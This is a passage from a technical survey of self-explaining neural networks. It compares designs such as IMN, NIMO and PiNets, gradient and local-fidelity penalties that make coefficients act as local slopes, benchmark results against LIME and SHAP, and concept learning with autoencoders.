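The lead over the mixture of experts, a closely related model that averages the predictions of several linear models, is about five clusters out of 142. The mixture had a slightly higher area under the ROC curve (85.4 against 84.2), so the accuracy figures are weak evidence for the design. The division into urban and rural is more convincing, because the network based it on the images and anyone can compare it with a map. Al-Shedivat and colleagues also checked for the failure described above. Knowing which linear model the network had selected left most of the uncertainty about poverty unresolved (77% for the urban model and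 72% for the rural one), so the survey answers still mattered.

Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018), in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, compare the design with LIME when the attributes are bad. They added random noise to the attributes but left the context clean. LIME explained an ordinary network that saw only the clean context, and it fitted that network's decisions almost perfectly using features that were nearly pure noise. The contextual network had to predict with the noisy attributes, and its error rose with the noise. Its user would have noticed the error, while LIME's user would have received a convincing but meaningless explanation. The test is a little hard on LIME, which normally derives its features from the input that the model sees, but it does show an advantage of predicting through the explanation, because bad features then reduce accuracy, which people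 measure anyway.

### A new linear model for every table row

Dividing the input is natural when there is a photograph and a survey. In a plain table, the columns that a reader wants to see in the explanation are often the same ones that should adjust the coefficients. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, let the coefficients depend on every column again. Their model, IMN, uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another model, to write a new linear model for each row:

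$$\hat{y} = w_0(x) + w_1(x)\,x_1 + \dots + w_p(x)\,x_p$$

This is the 2018 formula with raw inputs as concepts, plus an intercept $w_0$ that also changes from row to row. Training uses an L1 penalty on the weights and no gradient penalty. Kadra and colleagues say the hypernetwork learns by itself to give similar rows similar linear models, and call the resulting explanations a "free lunch".

Their results support the phrase as far as accuracy and speed go. On 35 classification datasets, IMN ranked significantly better than logistic regression and decision trees. It did not differ significantly from an ordinary network of the same architecture, or from CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees. IMN needs one pass through the network to predict and explain, whereas SHAP runs the model many times. On a census dataset with 48,842 rows, IMN took 0.02 seconds, while SHAP took 565 seconds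 to explain a comparable network.

The evidence for the explanations is weaker. On two interlocking half-moons of points, Kadra and colleagues used the linear model generated for one point to classify that point's neighbours. It classified 84% of them correctly with 10 neighbours from each class, and 77% with 200. The full network classified every point correctly, so even in the smaller neighbourhood the linear model disagreed with the network on about one neighbour in six.

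They also compared IMN with eight other explanation methods on three artificial datasets with known answers. Across 15 comparisons, IMN and a version of SHAP had the best score seven times each. But IMN did best on the linear data, where its explanations correlated at 0.999 with the true Shapley values, which SHAP estimates. On the smoothly nonlinear dataset, the correlation fell to 0.741, while the best version of SHAP stayed at 0.999.

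Nothing in IMN rules out the false coefficients from the beginning of this section, and Hammer and colleagues caught the model using them. They generated data from $y = 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with a little noise and looked at the linear model for one test point, where both features were slightly below zero:

| | True local value | IMN |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 |
| Coefficient of $x_1$ | 0.667 | −0.005 |
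| Coefficient of $x_2$ | 0.905 | 0.009 |

The mean squared error was 0.0115, close to the minimum of 0.0100 set by the noise, but in the explanation neither feature had any effect. This happened because the L1 penalty in Hammer and colleagues' version also covers the intercept, which acts like the coefficient of a feature that always equals 1. At this point $x_1$ was −0.10 and $x_2$ was −0.33, so using the intercept to produce the output incurred the smallest penalty. The absolute values of IMN's intercept and two coefficients add up to 0.61, compared with 2.54 for the true values.

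The coefficients don't always collapse. When Hammer and colleagues gave IMN a different internal network, the coefficients at the same point were 0.49 and 0.70, which are too small but recognisable, although the predictions were worse. On linear benchmark data, IMN's coefficients were close to correct. On data with abrupt steps, its importance scores correlated with Shapley values at only 0.34 on average over ten runs, while LIME's correlated at 0.82. So the unrestricted network sometimes finds good coefficients, but a user who sees only its accuracy can't tell when. To address this, Hammer and colleagues propose local fidelity regularization, which trains each linear model to also predict nearby points.

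### Global coefficients with local corrections

IMN also has no coefficient that holds for the whole population. Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, criticise it for this and start from the opposite end. Their model keeps one global coefficient $\beta_j$ for each feature and lets a network correct it for each input:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j\,\big(1 + g_j(x_{-j})\big)\,x_j, \qquad g_j(0) = 0$$

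$x_{-j}$ means all the features except $x_j$. Each feature is rescaled to have an average of zero, so the condition $g_j(0) = 0$ makes every correction zero when all features are at their averages.

The false solution from earlier is now impossible, because the coefficient of $x_1$ cannot depend on $x_1$. Each global coefficient $\beta_j$ is also exactly the slope of the prediction with respect to feature $j$ at the average input. Xu and colleagues tested whether the first restriction matters by letting each correction also depend on its own feature. The global coefficients then became mixed with the interactions between features, and their sizes were no longer meaningful.

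An example from NIMO shows how the global coefficient and the correction fit together. In the generated data, the term for $x_1$ was $3x_1(1 + \tanh(10x_2))$. The hyperbolic tangent rises steeply from −1 to 1 around zero, so the coefficient of $x_1$ is almost 6 when $x_2$ is 0.5 and almost 0 when $x_2$ is −0.5. When $x_2$ is at its average of 0, the coefficient is 3, which is the global value. NIMO recovered both this value and the correction curve from 200 training examples, and it gave a coefficient of zero to a third feature that had no influence.

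The individual corrections are less well determined than the global coefficients. For example, $y = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ equals 11 at the point $(2, 3)$. The model can treat the product as a correction to the first coefficient, which gives the coefficients (4, 1), or to the second, which gives (1, 3). Both satisfy every condition of the formula. A corrected coefficient is also not the full effect of its feature, because changing one feature changes the corrections to all the others, as Xu and colleagues' formula for the slope shows.

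NIMO can't represent $x_1^2$, because a feature would have to adjust its own coefficient, which the design doesn't allow. Xu and colleagues confirm that NIMO does badly on a sum of three squares and that adding squared columns to the table solves the problem. NIMO also has trouble with a pure product $x_1x_2$. The product's slope in both features is zero at the average, so both global coefficients should be zero, but the formula multiplies the corrections by these coefficients, which makes the corrections zero too.

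These limits reduce the amount of data NIMO needs. On artificial data with 50 features and 200 training examples, its mean squared error was 0.38, compared with 6.31 for IMN and 13.7 for an ordinary network. Xu and colleagues generated those data with linear coefficients and nonlinear corrections, which is the structure NIMO assumes, so its large lead is unsurprising. On three real datasets, it performed about as well as its competitors overall and did best on one, a set of superconductor measurements.

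### Fixed features and a decoder that shapes the coefficients

All the designs for tables and surveys start with features that people already understand. For images, the 2018 model has to learn its concepts, and the algebra supports Lobet and Chiaromonte's complaint that it then combines two black boxes. If both parts are free, the network can mix the concepts and adjust the coefficients to compensate:

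$$\theta_1 h_1 + \theta_2 h_2 = \theta_1\,(h_1 + h_2) + (\theta_2 - \theta_1)\,h_2$$

In the invented digit example, the stroke had a value of 0.8 and the loop 0.1, with coefficients of 2.0 and −1.0 for "7". If the first concept becomes "stroke plus loop" and keeps its coefficient, changing the loop's coefficient to −3.0 leaves the prediction the same, but the loop's contribution to the score goes from −0.1 to −0.3. Which version a user sees depends on the other terms in the training objective.

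Lobet and Chiaromonte fix the features, usually as the image's pixels, and learn only the coefficients. In their pointwise-interpretable networks, or PiNets, an encoder compresses the image into internal features, and a decoder expands these into a map with one coefficient per pixel. The model multiplies each pixel by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training rewards only accurate predictions, so nothing ties the coefficients to slopes, but the decoder's structure does restrict them.

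To see how much the decoder matters, Lobet and Chiaromonte made small images of squares, circles and triangles and trained models to detect whether there was a triangle. A good explanation should highlight the triangle pixels. They scored each model by multiplying the share of triangle pixels it highlighted by the share of other pixels it left dark. A map that gives every pixel a value of 0.5 scores 0.25.

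One version had a naive decoder, a simple layer that ignores which pixels are next to each other. It classified the images with high accuracy, but its maps scored close to chance. The encoder had already computed the answer, and the decoder only converted it into pixel coefficients that added up to the right total. Contextual explanation networks fail similarly when the context reveals the answer. The other versions used a decoder that enlarges a coarse map step by step, so that each coefficient depends mainly on the corresponding part of the image. Their maps highlighted the triangles, and before any tuning they did so better than Grad-CAM, a widely used post-hoc method. Training took about twice as long.

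Lobet and Chiaromonte improved the maps further by giving the model the correct explanation for a few images. With 25 maps that marked the triangles, about 3% of the training examples, the scores became nearly perfect and classification accuracy did not fall. This method is effective and needs little annotation when someone knows what the right explanation looks like. But it changes what the explanation is evidence for, because people have trained the model to highlight the regions they chose. Lobet and Chiaromonte warn that biased or incomplete annotations will produce flawed explanations.

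The other experiment used satellite images of floods to train two models with the same encoder and decoder. SegNet, a standard segmentation model, learned from maps in which people had marked every pixel as water or not. The PiNet learned only from the number of flooded and dry pixels in each image, and its coefficient map had to show where the water was.

| | SegNet | PiNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error for water (pixels) | 2,582 | 1,110 |
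| Water: overlap with the true area | 0.332 | 0.256 |
| Water: share detected | 0.904 | 0.802 |
| Dry land: overlap with the true area | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Dry land: share detected | 0.940 | 0.959 |

The overlap is the area that both the model and the human annotators marked, divided by the area that either marked. The PiNet found 80% of the water without being trained on maps of it, though its outlines were less accurate than SegNet's. Its smaller error in the first row is less impressive, because it was trained to minimise that error and SegNet was not.

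For this task, Lobet and Chiaromonte also replaced the pixel values in the sum with ones, so the model adds up its coefficients, each between 0 and 1, to get the flooded area. The coefficient map is easy to read because each coefficient is the share of a pixel that the model counts as water. But the satellite image no longer appears in the sum, so the connection between the image and the map is entirely inside the encoder and decoder.

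## Training penalties that make coefficients act as local slopes

Separate context variables, shared dictionaries and structured decoders all restrict the coefficients through the architecture. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead give the coefficient network the whole input and add a penalty to the training loss. They designed the penalty to enforce condition P3 of their definition, which limits how fast the coefficients may change.

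### How stable the coefficients need to be

P3 requires every input $x_0$ to have a neighbourhood in which

$$\lVert\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\rVert \le L\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_0)\rVert$$

This resembles Lipschitz continuity, the usual mathematical limit on how fast a function can change, except that the distance between two inputs is measured using their concept values. With $L = 2$, the coefficients can change by at most 0.2 when the concept values change by 0.1.

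How small $L$ has to be depends on how people use an explanation. Someone who has the explanation for $x_0$ can predict the output for a similar input $x$ by keeping the old coefficients and inserting the new concept values. The model uses new coefficients as well, so this prediction is off by

$$\big(\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\big)^{\top} h(x)$$

Under P3, the error is at most $L\lVert h(x)\rVert$ times the change in the concepts. The change in output that the reader predicts is at most $\lVert\theta(x_0)\rVert$ times that change. P3 therefore guarantees a useful prediction only if $L\lVert h(x)\rVert$ is much smaller than $\lVert\theta(x_0)\rVert$.

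Take the function $y = x_1 + 3x_2$ again, with the raw inputs as concepts. The coefficients (1, 3) never change, so $L = 0$. The false rule $\theta_1 = (x_1 + 3x_2)/x_1$, $\theta_2 = 0$ gives coefficients (7, 0) at (2, 4). It also satisfies P3 there, but only if $L$ is at least 3.4. $L\lVert h\rVert$ is then about 15, while $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is 7. The guarantee is not useful here because the permitted error is about twice the largest change a reader could predict from the coefficients.

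### Deriving the penalty from the chain rule

Checking P3 directly would mean searching the neighbourhood of every training example for the worst case, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola look for something easier to compute. If the coefficients were constants, the output would be a linear function of the concepts, and its slope with respect to concept $i$ would be $\theta_i$. They therefore want the coefficients at each input to behave like the slopes of the output with respect to the concepts, which they write as $\nabla_z f$ with $z = h(x)$.

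This is hard to enforce directly, because the model computes its concepts from the input and nobody can nudge one concept while leaving the rest of the network alone. Slopes with respect to the input are easy to compute, however, and the Jacobian $J_h$ of the concepts converts one kind of slope into the other:

$$\nabla_x f(x) = \nabla_z f \cdot J_h(x)$$

Putting $\theta(x)$ in place of $\nabla_z f$ gives a condition whose terms software can calculate. The gradient penalty is the size of the mismatch:

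$$\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x) \rVert$$

In the earlier example, the concepts are $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1x_2$, and the output is $3h_1 + 2h_2$. At the point (2, 5), the concepts are 7 and 10, the output is 41, and its slopes in the raw inputs are 13 and 7. The coefficients (3, 2) convert to these slopes, so the penalty is zero. The coefficients (1, 3.4) also give 41, but they convert to slopes of 18 and 7.8, so the penalty is 5.1.

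Nowosadko and colleagues still trained with the same penalty in 2025, adjusting its weight $\lambda$ to influence the stability of their mobile-network model's explanations.

### The penalty limits a weighted sum of changes

The 2018 paper stops at this formula, but one more step shows what the penalty measures. The output is a sum of products, and by the product rule its slope has two parts:

$$\nabla f = \sum_i \theta_i \nabla h_i + \sum_i h_i \nabla \theta_i$$

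The first part is the slope that the model would have with frozen coefficients, which is $\theta^{\top} J_h$. Subtracting it leaves

$$\text{gradient penalty} = \Big\lVert \sum_i h_i(x)\, \nabla\theta_i(x) \Big\rVert$$

The penalty therefore measures how much changes in the coefficients contribute to the slope. For $y = x_1 + 3x_2$ at (2, 4), the coefficients (1, 3) don't change and the penalty is 0. Under the false rule, the first coefficient has slopes of −3 and 1.5. Multiplying by $x_1 = 2$ gives (−6, 3), a vector of length 6.7. The original formula gives the same vector when it subtracts the coefficients (7, 0) from the true slopes (1, 3).

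When the penalty is zero, a reader can correctly predict the effect of a tiny change in the input by holding the coefficients fixed. A tiny change that leaves every concept the same also leaves the output the same. Without the penalty, the coefficient network could respond to details that no concept captures, because it takes the raw input.

But a zero penalty doesn't imply P3, because the changes of separate coefficients can cancel in the sum. Consider the function $f = x_1^2/x_2$ with raw inputs as concepts and its two slopes as coefficients:

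| Input | Output | Coefficients | Contributions | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 8 | (8, −16) | 16 and −8 | 0 |
| (2, 0.4) | 10 | (10, −25) | 20 and −10 | 0 |

A reader using the first explanation would predict 9.6 for the second input, close to the true value of 10. But the second coefficient grows by more than half when $x_2$ changes by only 0.1. At the first input, P3 holds only if $L$ is at least 66.

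A model with learned concepts can violate P3 even when the penalty is zero. Suppose two concepts are always equal, and both are 2 for a certain object. The coefficient network could return (1, 3) for the object on a dark background and (−50, 54) on a bright one, moving smoothly between the two. The output stays at 8 and the penalty at zero because one coefficient rises as fast as the other falls. No value of $L$ satisfies P3, since the coefficients change while the concepts stay the same.

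Because the sum weights each coefficient's rate of change by its concept's value, a coefficient can change quickly with almost no penalty when its concept is close to zero. Such a concept adds little to the output, but someone who asks what would happen if it appeared can't assume that its coefficient would stay the same.

In the other direction, a small $L$ does keep the penalty small unless the concepts or their slopes are large. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) overstates the penalty's effect by describing the stability of $\theta(x)$ as guaranteed. The same paper discusses PrototypeDL, a related model whose concepts measure how close an input is to learned typical examples. PrototypeDL's coefficients are the same for every input, so it satisfies P3 with $L = 0$ and needs no penalty.

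Ji and colleagues note that later self-explaining models often dropped the tie between coefficients and gradients. For example, *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2021) presents a time-series model with a penalty on the squared change in the coefficients from one time step to the next. Squared changes cannot cancel, so this penalty controls stability more directly, but it no longer makes the coefficients match slopes.

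### Without an intercept, exact slopes force proportionality

A penalty of zero at every input would also restrict what the model can predict. If the concepts are the raw inputs, the penalty is simply $\lVert\nabla f - \theta\rVert$, and zero means $\theta(x) = \nabla f(x)$. The published formula has no intercept, so the output is $\theta(x)^{\top}x$, and therefore

$$f(x) = x^{\top}\nabla f(x)$$

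By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, a function has this property exactly when it scales in proportion to its input, so that $f(cx) = c\,f(x)$ for every positive number $c$. For example, a model of bicycle rentals would have to predict twice as many rentals whenever temperature, wind speed and all other features doubled.

The restriction is even tighter if the inputs surround zero. Scaling an input doesn't change its slopes, so the coefficients are the same everywhere along a straight line that starts at zero. All these lines share that starting point, and a standard neural network's outputs vary continuously, so the coefficients on every line must equal those at zero. The model then has only one set of coefficients, which makes it an ordinary linear regression. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rescaled the features of their UCI benchmark data to an average of zero, as is usual for tabular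 data, so zero lies in the middle of the data.

Real training applies the penalty only at the training examples and balances it against accuracy, so it doesn't go this far. But the two goals still conflict for the same reason. For $y = x_1x_2$ at (2, 4), the slopes are 4 and 2, so the contributions would be 8 and 8, which add up to 16 when the output is 8. The coefficients closest to the slopes whose contributions do add up to 8 are (3.2, 0.4), with a penalty of 1.8. A reader would think that the output is eight times as sensitive to the first feature as to the second, when it is only twice as sensitive.

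Bias-free ReLU networks avoid the conflict in a different way. Their output scales in proportion to their input, and their coefficients equal their slopes, but they aren't linear because the coefficients jump when a unit switches on or off. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) uses this scaling property to speed up Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method that averages the slopes at many points between a reference input and the actual one. The average usually takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. In a bias-free network with zero as the reference, the slopes are the same at all those points, so one calculation is enough.

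Removing the bias terms reduced accuracy only slightly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The share of images whose correct label was among the network's top five predictions fell from 90.44% to 90.25% for one standard network (VGG16) and from 92.56% to 91.12% for another (ResNet-50). Hesse and colleagues also point out that removing the terms has drawbacks, since an all-zero input then always produces a zero output, and features close to zero generally get little credit, which can be misleading.

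So an ordinary network can provide contributions that equal slope times input and add up to the output, without a coefficient network or a gradient penalty, but its coefficients cannot change gradually. When the inputs surround zero, a model without an intercept can have coefficients that are exact slopes and change gradually only if it is linear.

Much the same result holds for learned concepts if they can vary independently. If the penalty were zero everywhere, doubling all the concepts would double every score.

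### With an intercept, the coefficients are a gradient map

An intercept that also varies from input to input removes the restriction. For any smooth function $F$, set

$$\theta(x) = \nabla F(x), \qquad \theta_0(x) = F(x) - x^{\top}\nabla F(x)$$

Adding $\theta_0(x)$ to $\theta(x)^{\top}x$ gives $F(x)$. The coefficients equal the slopes everywhere, so the gradient penalty is zero. But this is possible for every smooth function, including those whose slopes fluctuate sharply, so the penalty alone no longer makes the model simpler or its explanations more stable.

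The coefficients then equal the values that a post-hoc gradient map would compute for the same function. The self-explaining network outputs them with the prediction, without a separate calculation, but they give the reader no new information. Any additional smoothness has to come from elsewhere, such as the size of the coefficient network or another training term.

The intercept can also make the contributions harder to interpret. For $y = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), the output is 11 and the slopes are 4 and 3. The contributions are therefore 8 and 9, and the intercept must be −6 for the terms to sum to 11. The product $x_1x_2$ adds 6 to the output but is counted in both contributions, so the intercept subtracts one copy. The coefficients correctly describe how the output responds to a small change in either feature, but the contributions are not fair shares of the output. Hammer and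 colleagues leave the fair division of such interactions to future work and suggest borrowing principles from game theory.

### Slopes are local, and training on them is expensive

Even an exact slope may not be what the reader needs. The function $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ stays within 0.1 of a straight line of slope 1, but its slope varies between −4 and 6. An explanation based on that slope would give the effect of $x$ as 6 per unit at $x = 0$ and −4 per unit at $x = 0.063$. Both values are accurate for a tiny step but useless for a step of 0.5.

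Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) make the same criticism of gradient-based penalties in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*. They plot a curve whose linear approximations at 0.4 and 0.5 differ radically, and note that such approximations can't be adjusted to a larger or smaller neighbourhood.

The gradient penalty is also expensive. An ordinary training step runs the network forwards to get the output and then backwards to find out how each weight should change. With the penalty, the loss itself contains slopes, so the software has to compute the slopes and then differentiate that whole computation again. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, counts the most time-consuming operations for a network with $L$ layers:

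| Training step | Operations | With 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $2L - 1$ | 19 |
| Penalty on the slopes of one output | $5L - 2$ | 48 |
| Penalty on the slopes of each of $C$ outputs | $2L - 1 + C(3L - 1)$ | 309 for 10 outputs |

These counts are for a penalty on the slopes of a single network. A self-explaining network with learned concepts also needs the Jacobian of its encoder. For ReLU networks, Etmann gives a procedure that saves up to a third of the work on the penalty when there are many outputs. With 10 layers and 10 outputs, the penalty alone then takes 219 operations instead of 300. (The 309 in the table also includes 9 operations for the prediction loss.)

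ReLU networks cause another difficulty because their slopes are constant within regions of the input space and jump at the boundaries. The penalty can therefore jump too as the weights change. In Etmann's experiment with a small network trained to fit a sine curve, averaging over a batch of examples smoothed out much of this jumping.

### Testing an explanation on nearby points

An alternative is to check whether an explanation predicts the model's output at nearby points. Plumb and colleagues based a penalty on this idea for models without special structure. During training, they sample points around each example, fit a linear model to the network's outputs at those points and penalise the error of that fit. The network learns to behave in a way that post-hoc methods such as LIME can describe accurately.

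In a user study, 54 people changed the features of a case, guided by a model's explanations, until the predicted price fell within a target range. They needed 8.0 changes on average with the penalised model and 11.5 with a normally trained one. This suggests that explanations that are accurate over a neighbourhood are more useful in practice.

Plumb and colleagues also compared their method with a self-explaining network on breast cancer data. They call the explanations "generally comparable" when the self-explaining network explains itself and LIME explains their strongly penalised model, but the individual results differ widely. The self-explaining network's coefficients predicted nearby outputs more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.000031 against 0.0035 for LIME. However, its explanations changed much more between nearby points (0.0021 against 0.000024 on their measure, where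 lower is better).

### Local fidelity regularization, step by step

Hammer and colleagues apply the neighbourhood test to a model's own coefficients. Their starting point is IMN, the hypernetwork that writes a linear model with an intercept for every row of a table. They describe the gradient penalty as the ideal remedy for false coefficients like (7, 0), but reject it because exact slopes pick up noise and because differentiating twice takes too much time and memory. Their replacement, local fidelity regularization, works as follows:

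1. Take a training example, the anchor $x$, and pick a neighbour $x'$ of the same class. In regression, the neighbour should have a similar target value.
2. Choose a random point on the straight line between them: $\tilde{x} = x + \alpha(x' - x)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
3. Predict the output at $\tilde{x}$ with the intercept and coefficients that the network wrote for the anchor.
4. Run the full network on $\tilde{x}$, for which it writes new coefficients, and square the difference between the two predictions.

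The penalty is the average over $K$ such points, and $\gamma$ sets its weight in the loss. The interpolation comes from SMOTE, a technique for creating artificial examples of rare classes. Hammer and colleagues use it because real neighbours may be too far apart in a table with many columns.

Suppose a network predicts $y = x_1 + 3x_2$ perfectly. The anchor is (2, 4), the neighbour is (4, 4) and the random point falls halfway, at (3, 4), where the output is 15. The table compares the new penalty with the gradient penalty for five explanations of the anchor:

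| Intercept and coefficients at (2, 4) | Gradient penalty | Prediction for (3, 4) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0; (1, 3) | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 0; (1.4, 2.8) | 0.45 | 15.4 | 0.16 |
| 0; (0, 3.5) | 1.1 | 14 | 1 |
| 0; (7, 0) | 6.7 | 21 | 36 |
| 14; (0, 0) | 3.2 | 14 | 1 |

Near the anchor, the error is approximately the step to the new point multiplied by the mismatch between slopes and coefficients. The method is therefore a version of the gradient penalty that works over a finite distance, so small ripples like those in the sine example affect it much less.

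This penalty checks only the directions in which the neighbours lie, and preferring neighbours with similar targets makes it less effective against one kind of false explanation. The explanation in the last row of the table attributes the entire output to the intercept and none to the features. If the neighbour were (5, 3), which has the same target of 14, the function would be flat along the line between the two points, and this explanation would receive no penalty. Training therefore needs neighbours whose targets differ at least a little.

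The computational efficiency that Hammer and colleagues claim for their method depends on the number of artificial points, $K$, and the number of outputs. Each artificial point needs a forward and a backward pass, so by a rough version of Etmann's count, a ten-layer network needs $19(K + 1)$ operations. With one output, a gradient penalty needs 48 operations, and their method needs fewer only when $K = 1$. With ten classes, the gradient penalty needs 309, and their method needs fewer for up to 15 points.

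### A test with known slopes

The clearest test uses data from $y = 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ plus a little noise. This is the function on which plain IMN had moved almost everything into the intercept. Hammer and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples and inspected the linear model for one arbitrarily chosen test point. They chose $\gamma$ on validation data, using a score that weights predictive performance and the accuracy of the coefficients on nearby points equally.

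They ran the test with two networks for writing the coefficients, a plain multilayer network and TabResNet, a more complex design for tables:

| | True value | Plain network, IMN | Plain network, regularized | TabResNet, IMN | TabResNet, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 | 0.888 | 0.967 |
| Coefficient of $x_1$ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 | 0.488 | 0.567 |
| Coefficient of $x_2$ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 | 0.702 | 0.904 |
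| Test error (at best 0.0100) | | 0.0115 | 0.0118 | 0.0444 | 0.0244 |

With the plain network, the penalty took the explanation from useless to almost exactly right, while the test error barely changed. With TabResNet, the penalty nearly halved the error, but the coefficient of $x_1$ remained about 15% too small.

The function is smooth, with only two features and one simple interaction, and the coefficients come from a single point. The result is still strong evidence that the penalty can fix this particular failure, because plain IMN did so badly at the same point with the same data.

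### Results on XAI-Bench

Hammer and colleagues tested the method more broadly on XAI-Bench, a set of artificial datasets for evaluating explanations. The functions they used were linear, smoothly nonlinear or piecewise with abrupt steps. They used LIME and SHAP to explain an ordinary TabResNet, while IMN and its regularized version produced their own explanations.

Their main measure, scaled infidelity, compares the model's actual response to a small disturbance with the response that the explanation predicts. After they adjust for the size of the disturbance, it amounts to the mean squared error of the slopes. These are the averages over ten runs with TabResNet, where lower is better:

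| Function | LIME | SHAP | IMN | Regularized IMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Nonlinear | 0.43 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Piecewise | 3.20 | 4.38 | 3.95 | 0.13 |

The regularized model clearly did best on the two harder functions, but the comparison favours it. Hammer and colleagues introduced the error measure themselves, and it is very close to what their penalty minimises during training. Training can lower this error by making the model smoother as well as by correcting the coefficients. SHAP divides a prediction into shares rather than estimating slopes, and LIME had to describe a network that wasn't trained to be easy to describe.

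The other four measures assess whether an explanation ranks the features correctly. Two of them retrain the model after removing features. Higher is better for all four, and the random column shows the scores of arbitrary numbers:

| | Random | LIME | SHAP | IMN | Regularized IMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nonlinear** | | | | | |
| Faithfulness | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness with retraining | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.26 | 1.38 | 1.29 |
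| Monotonicity with retraining | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Correlation with Shapley values | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| **Piecewise** | | | | | |
| Faithfulness | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Faithfulness with retraining | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Monotonicity with retraining | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Correlation with Shapley values | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

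The regularized model did not come first on any of these eight comparisons. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, and the monotonicity measure looks unreliable because random numbers scored better on it than most of the real explanations. The model improved most clearly over plain IMN on the piecewise function, where the correlation with Shapley values rose from 0.34 to 0.81. On linear data, all the real explanations had similar scores. Better slopes therefore didn't generally lead to a better ranking of the features, and a user who only wants to know which features matter most would do about as well with LIME or SHAP.

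The size of the improvement also depends on the network that writes the coefficients. Hammer and colleagues repeated the test with a plain multilayer network, with FT-Transformer, which treats each column as a token, and with NODE, which is built from smooth decision trees. Scaled infidelity on the piecewise function was:

| Network | IMN | Regularized IMN |
|---|---|---|
| TabResNet | 3.95 | 0.13 |
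| Plain multilayer network | 4.47 | 3.45 |
| FT-Transformer | 19.11 | 3.61 |
| NODE | 3.12 | 2.34 |

The penalty helped every time, but only TabResNet reached a low error. The plain network still had an error of 3.45 on the function with steps, although it had recovered the slopes of the smooth function almost perfectly. Its correlation with Shapley values on the function with steps was −0.02, so its ranking of the features was no better than chance.

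## Learning concepts through reconstruction and sparsity

A penalty can make a coefficient match the local slope, but the coefficient is useful only if the reader knows what it multiplies. Column headings provide that information for a table, but images have no headings, so the 2018 image models have to learn their own concepts.

### Why pixels make poor concepts

According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, explanations in terms of pixels are often noisy, hard to analyse coherently and sensitive to invisible artifacts. Adding the same constant to every pixel can also change them. Suppose that a file stores black as 0 and white as 1, and that the pixels themselves are the concepts. A black background pixel then contributes nothing to any score, however large its coefficient, so the empty space that distinguishes a 7 from a 9 never appears among the contributions. If an engineer subtracts the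 average brightness first, black becomes a negative number and the same empty space can contribute, even though the picture hasn't changed.

A pixel also has no fixed meaning, because shifting a digit three pixels to the right changes which pixels contain ink. The definition of a self-explaining model requires a small number of concepts, but an MNIST digit has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values.

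Ideally, experts would supply better units, as doctors can for tumours. Where they can't, the model has to learn its concepts from data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call this task ill-defined and propose a minimal set of requirements:

- Fidelity: the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input.
- Diversity: a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent an input.
- Grounding: people can understand each concept immediately.

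A separate mechanism is meant to meet each requirement: an autoencoder for fidelity, a sparsity penalty for diversity, and a display of top-activating examples for grounding. Only the first two affect training, because the examples are chosen after the concepts have been learned.

### Rebuilding an image from a few numbers

An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input through a bottleneck. The encoder turns the 784 pixels of a digit image into, say, five numbers, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct all 784 pixels from those five. Five numbers can't describe an arbitrary picture, so the copy can be good only if the encoder exploits regularities in the data, such as ink forming continuous strokes.

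In a self-explaining network, the concept encoder is the first half. The decoder helps only during training, and the prediction doesn't use it. If $\hat{x} = h_{dec}(h(x))$ is the copy, the usual reconstruction loss is the sum of squared differences over all pixels:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \sum_j (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

A pixel that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the reconstruction loss, which is zero for a perfect copy. Minimizing this loss favors concepts from which the decoder can reconstruct the image.

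The usual sparsity penalty adds up the absolute values of the concepts, so the whole concept loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \mu \sum_i |h_i(x)|$$

where $\mu$ sets the weight of sparsity. The second term rewards an encoder that leaves most concepts at zero for any one image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola never write out their own sparsity term. Their formula for the loss contains only the reconstruction, with the weight $\xi$, and their appendix then calls $\xi$ the sparsity strength and sets it to 0.00002.

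The encoder can reduce the sum of absolute values without making the concepts sparser. Learned concepts have no natural units, so the encoder can halve them all, which halves the penalty, while the decoder and the coefficient network compensate. Designers therefore also have to fix the scale, for example by limiting the size of the decoder's weights.

### Two encoders with the same loss

Suppose each image contains one or both of two strokes, a top bar and a loop, and the three possible combinations are equally common. Encoder A has one concept for each stroke. Encoder B uses "bar minus loop" as its first concept and "loop" as its second. B's decoder can still redraw every image, because adding the two concepts gives the bar.

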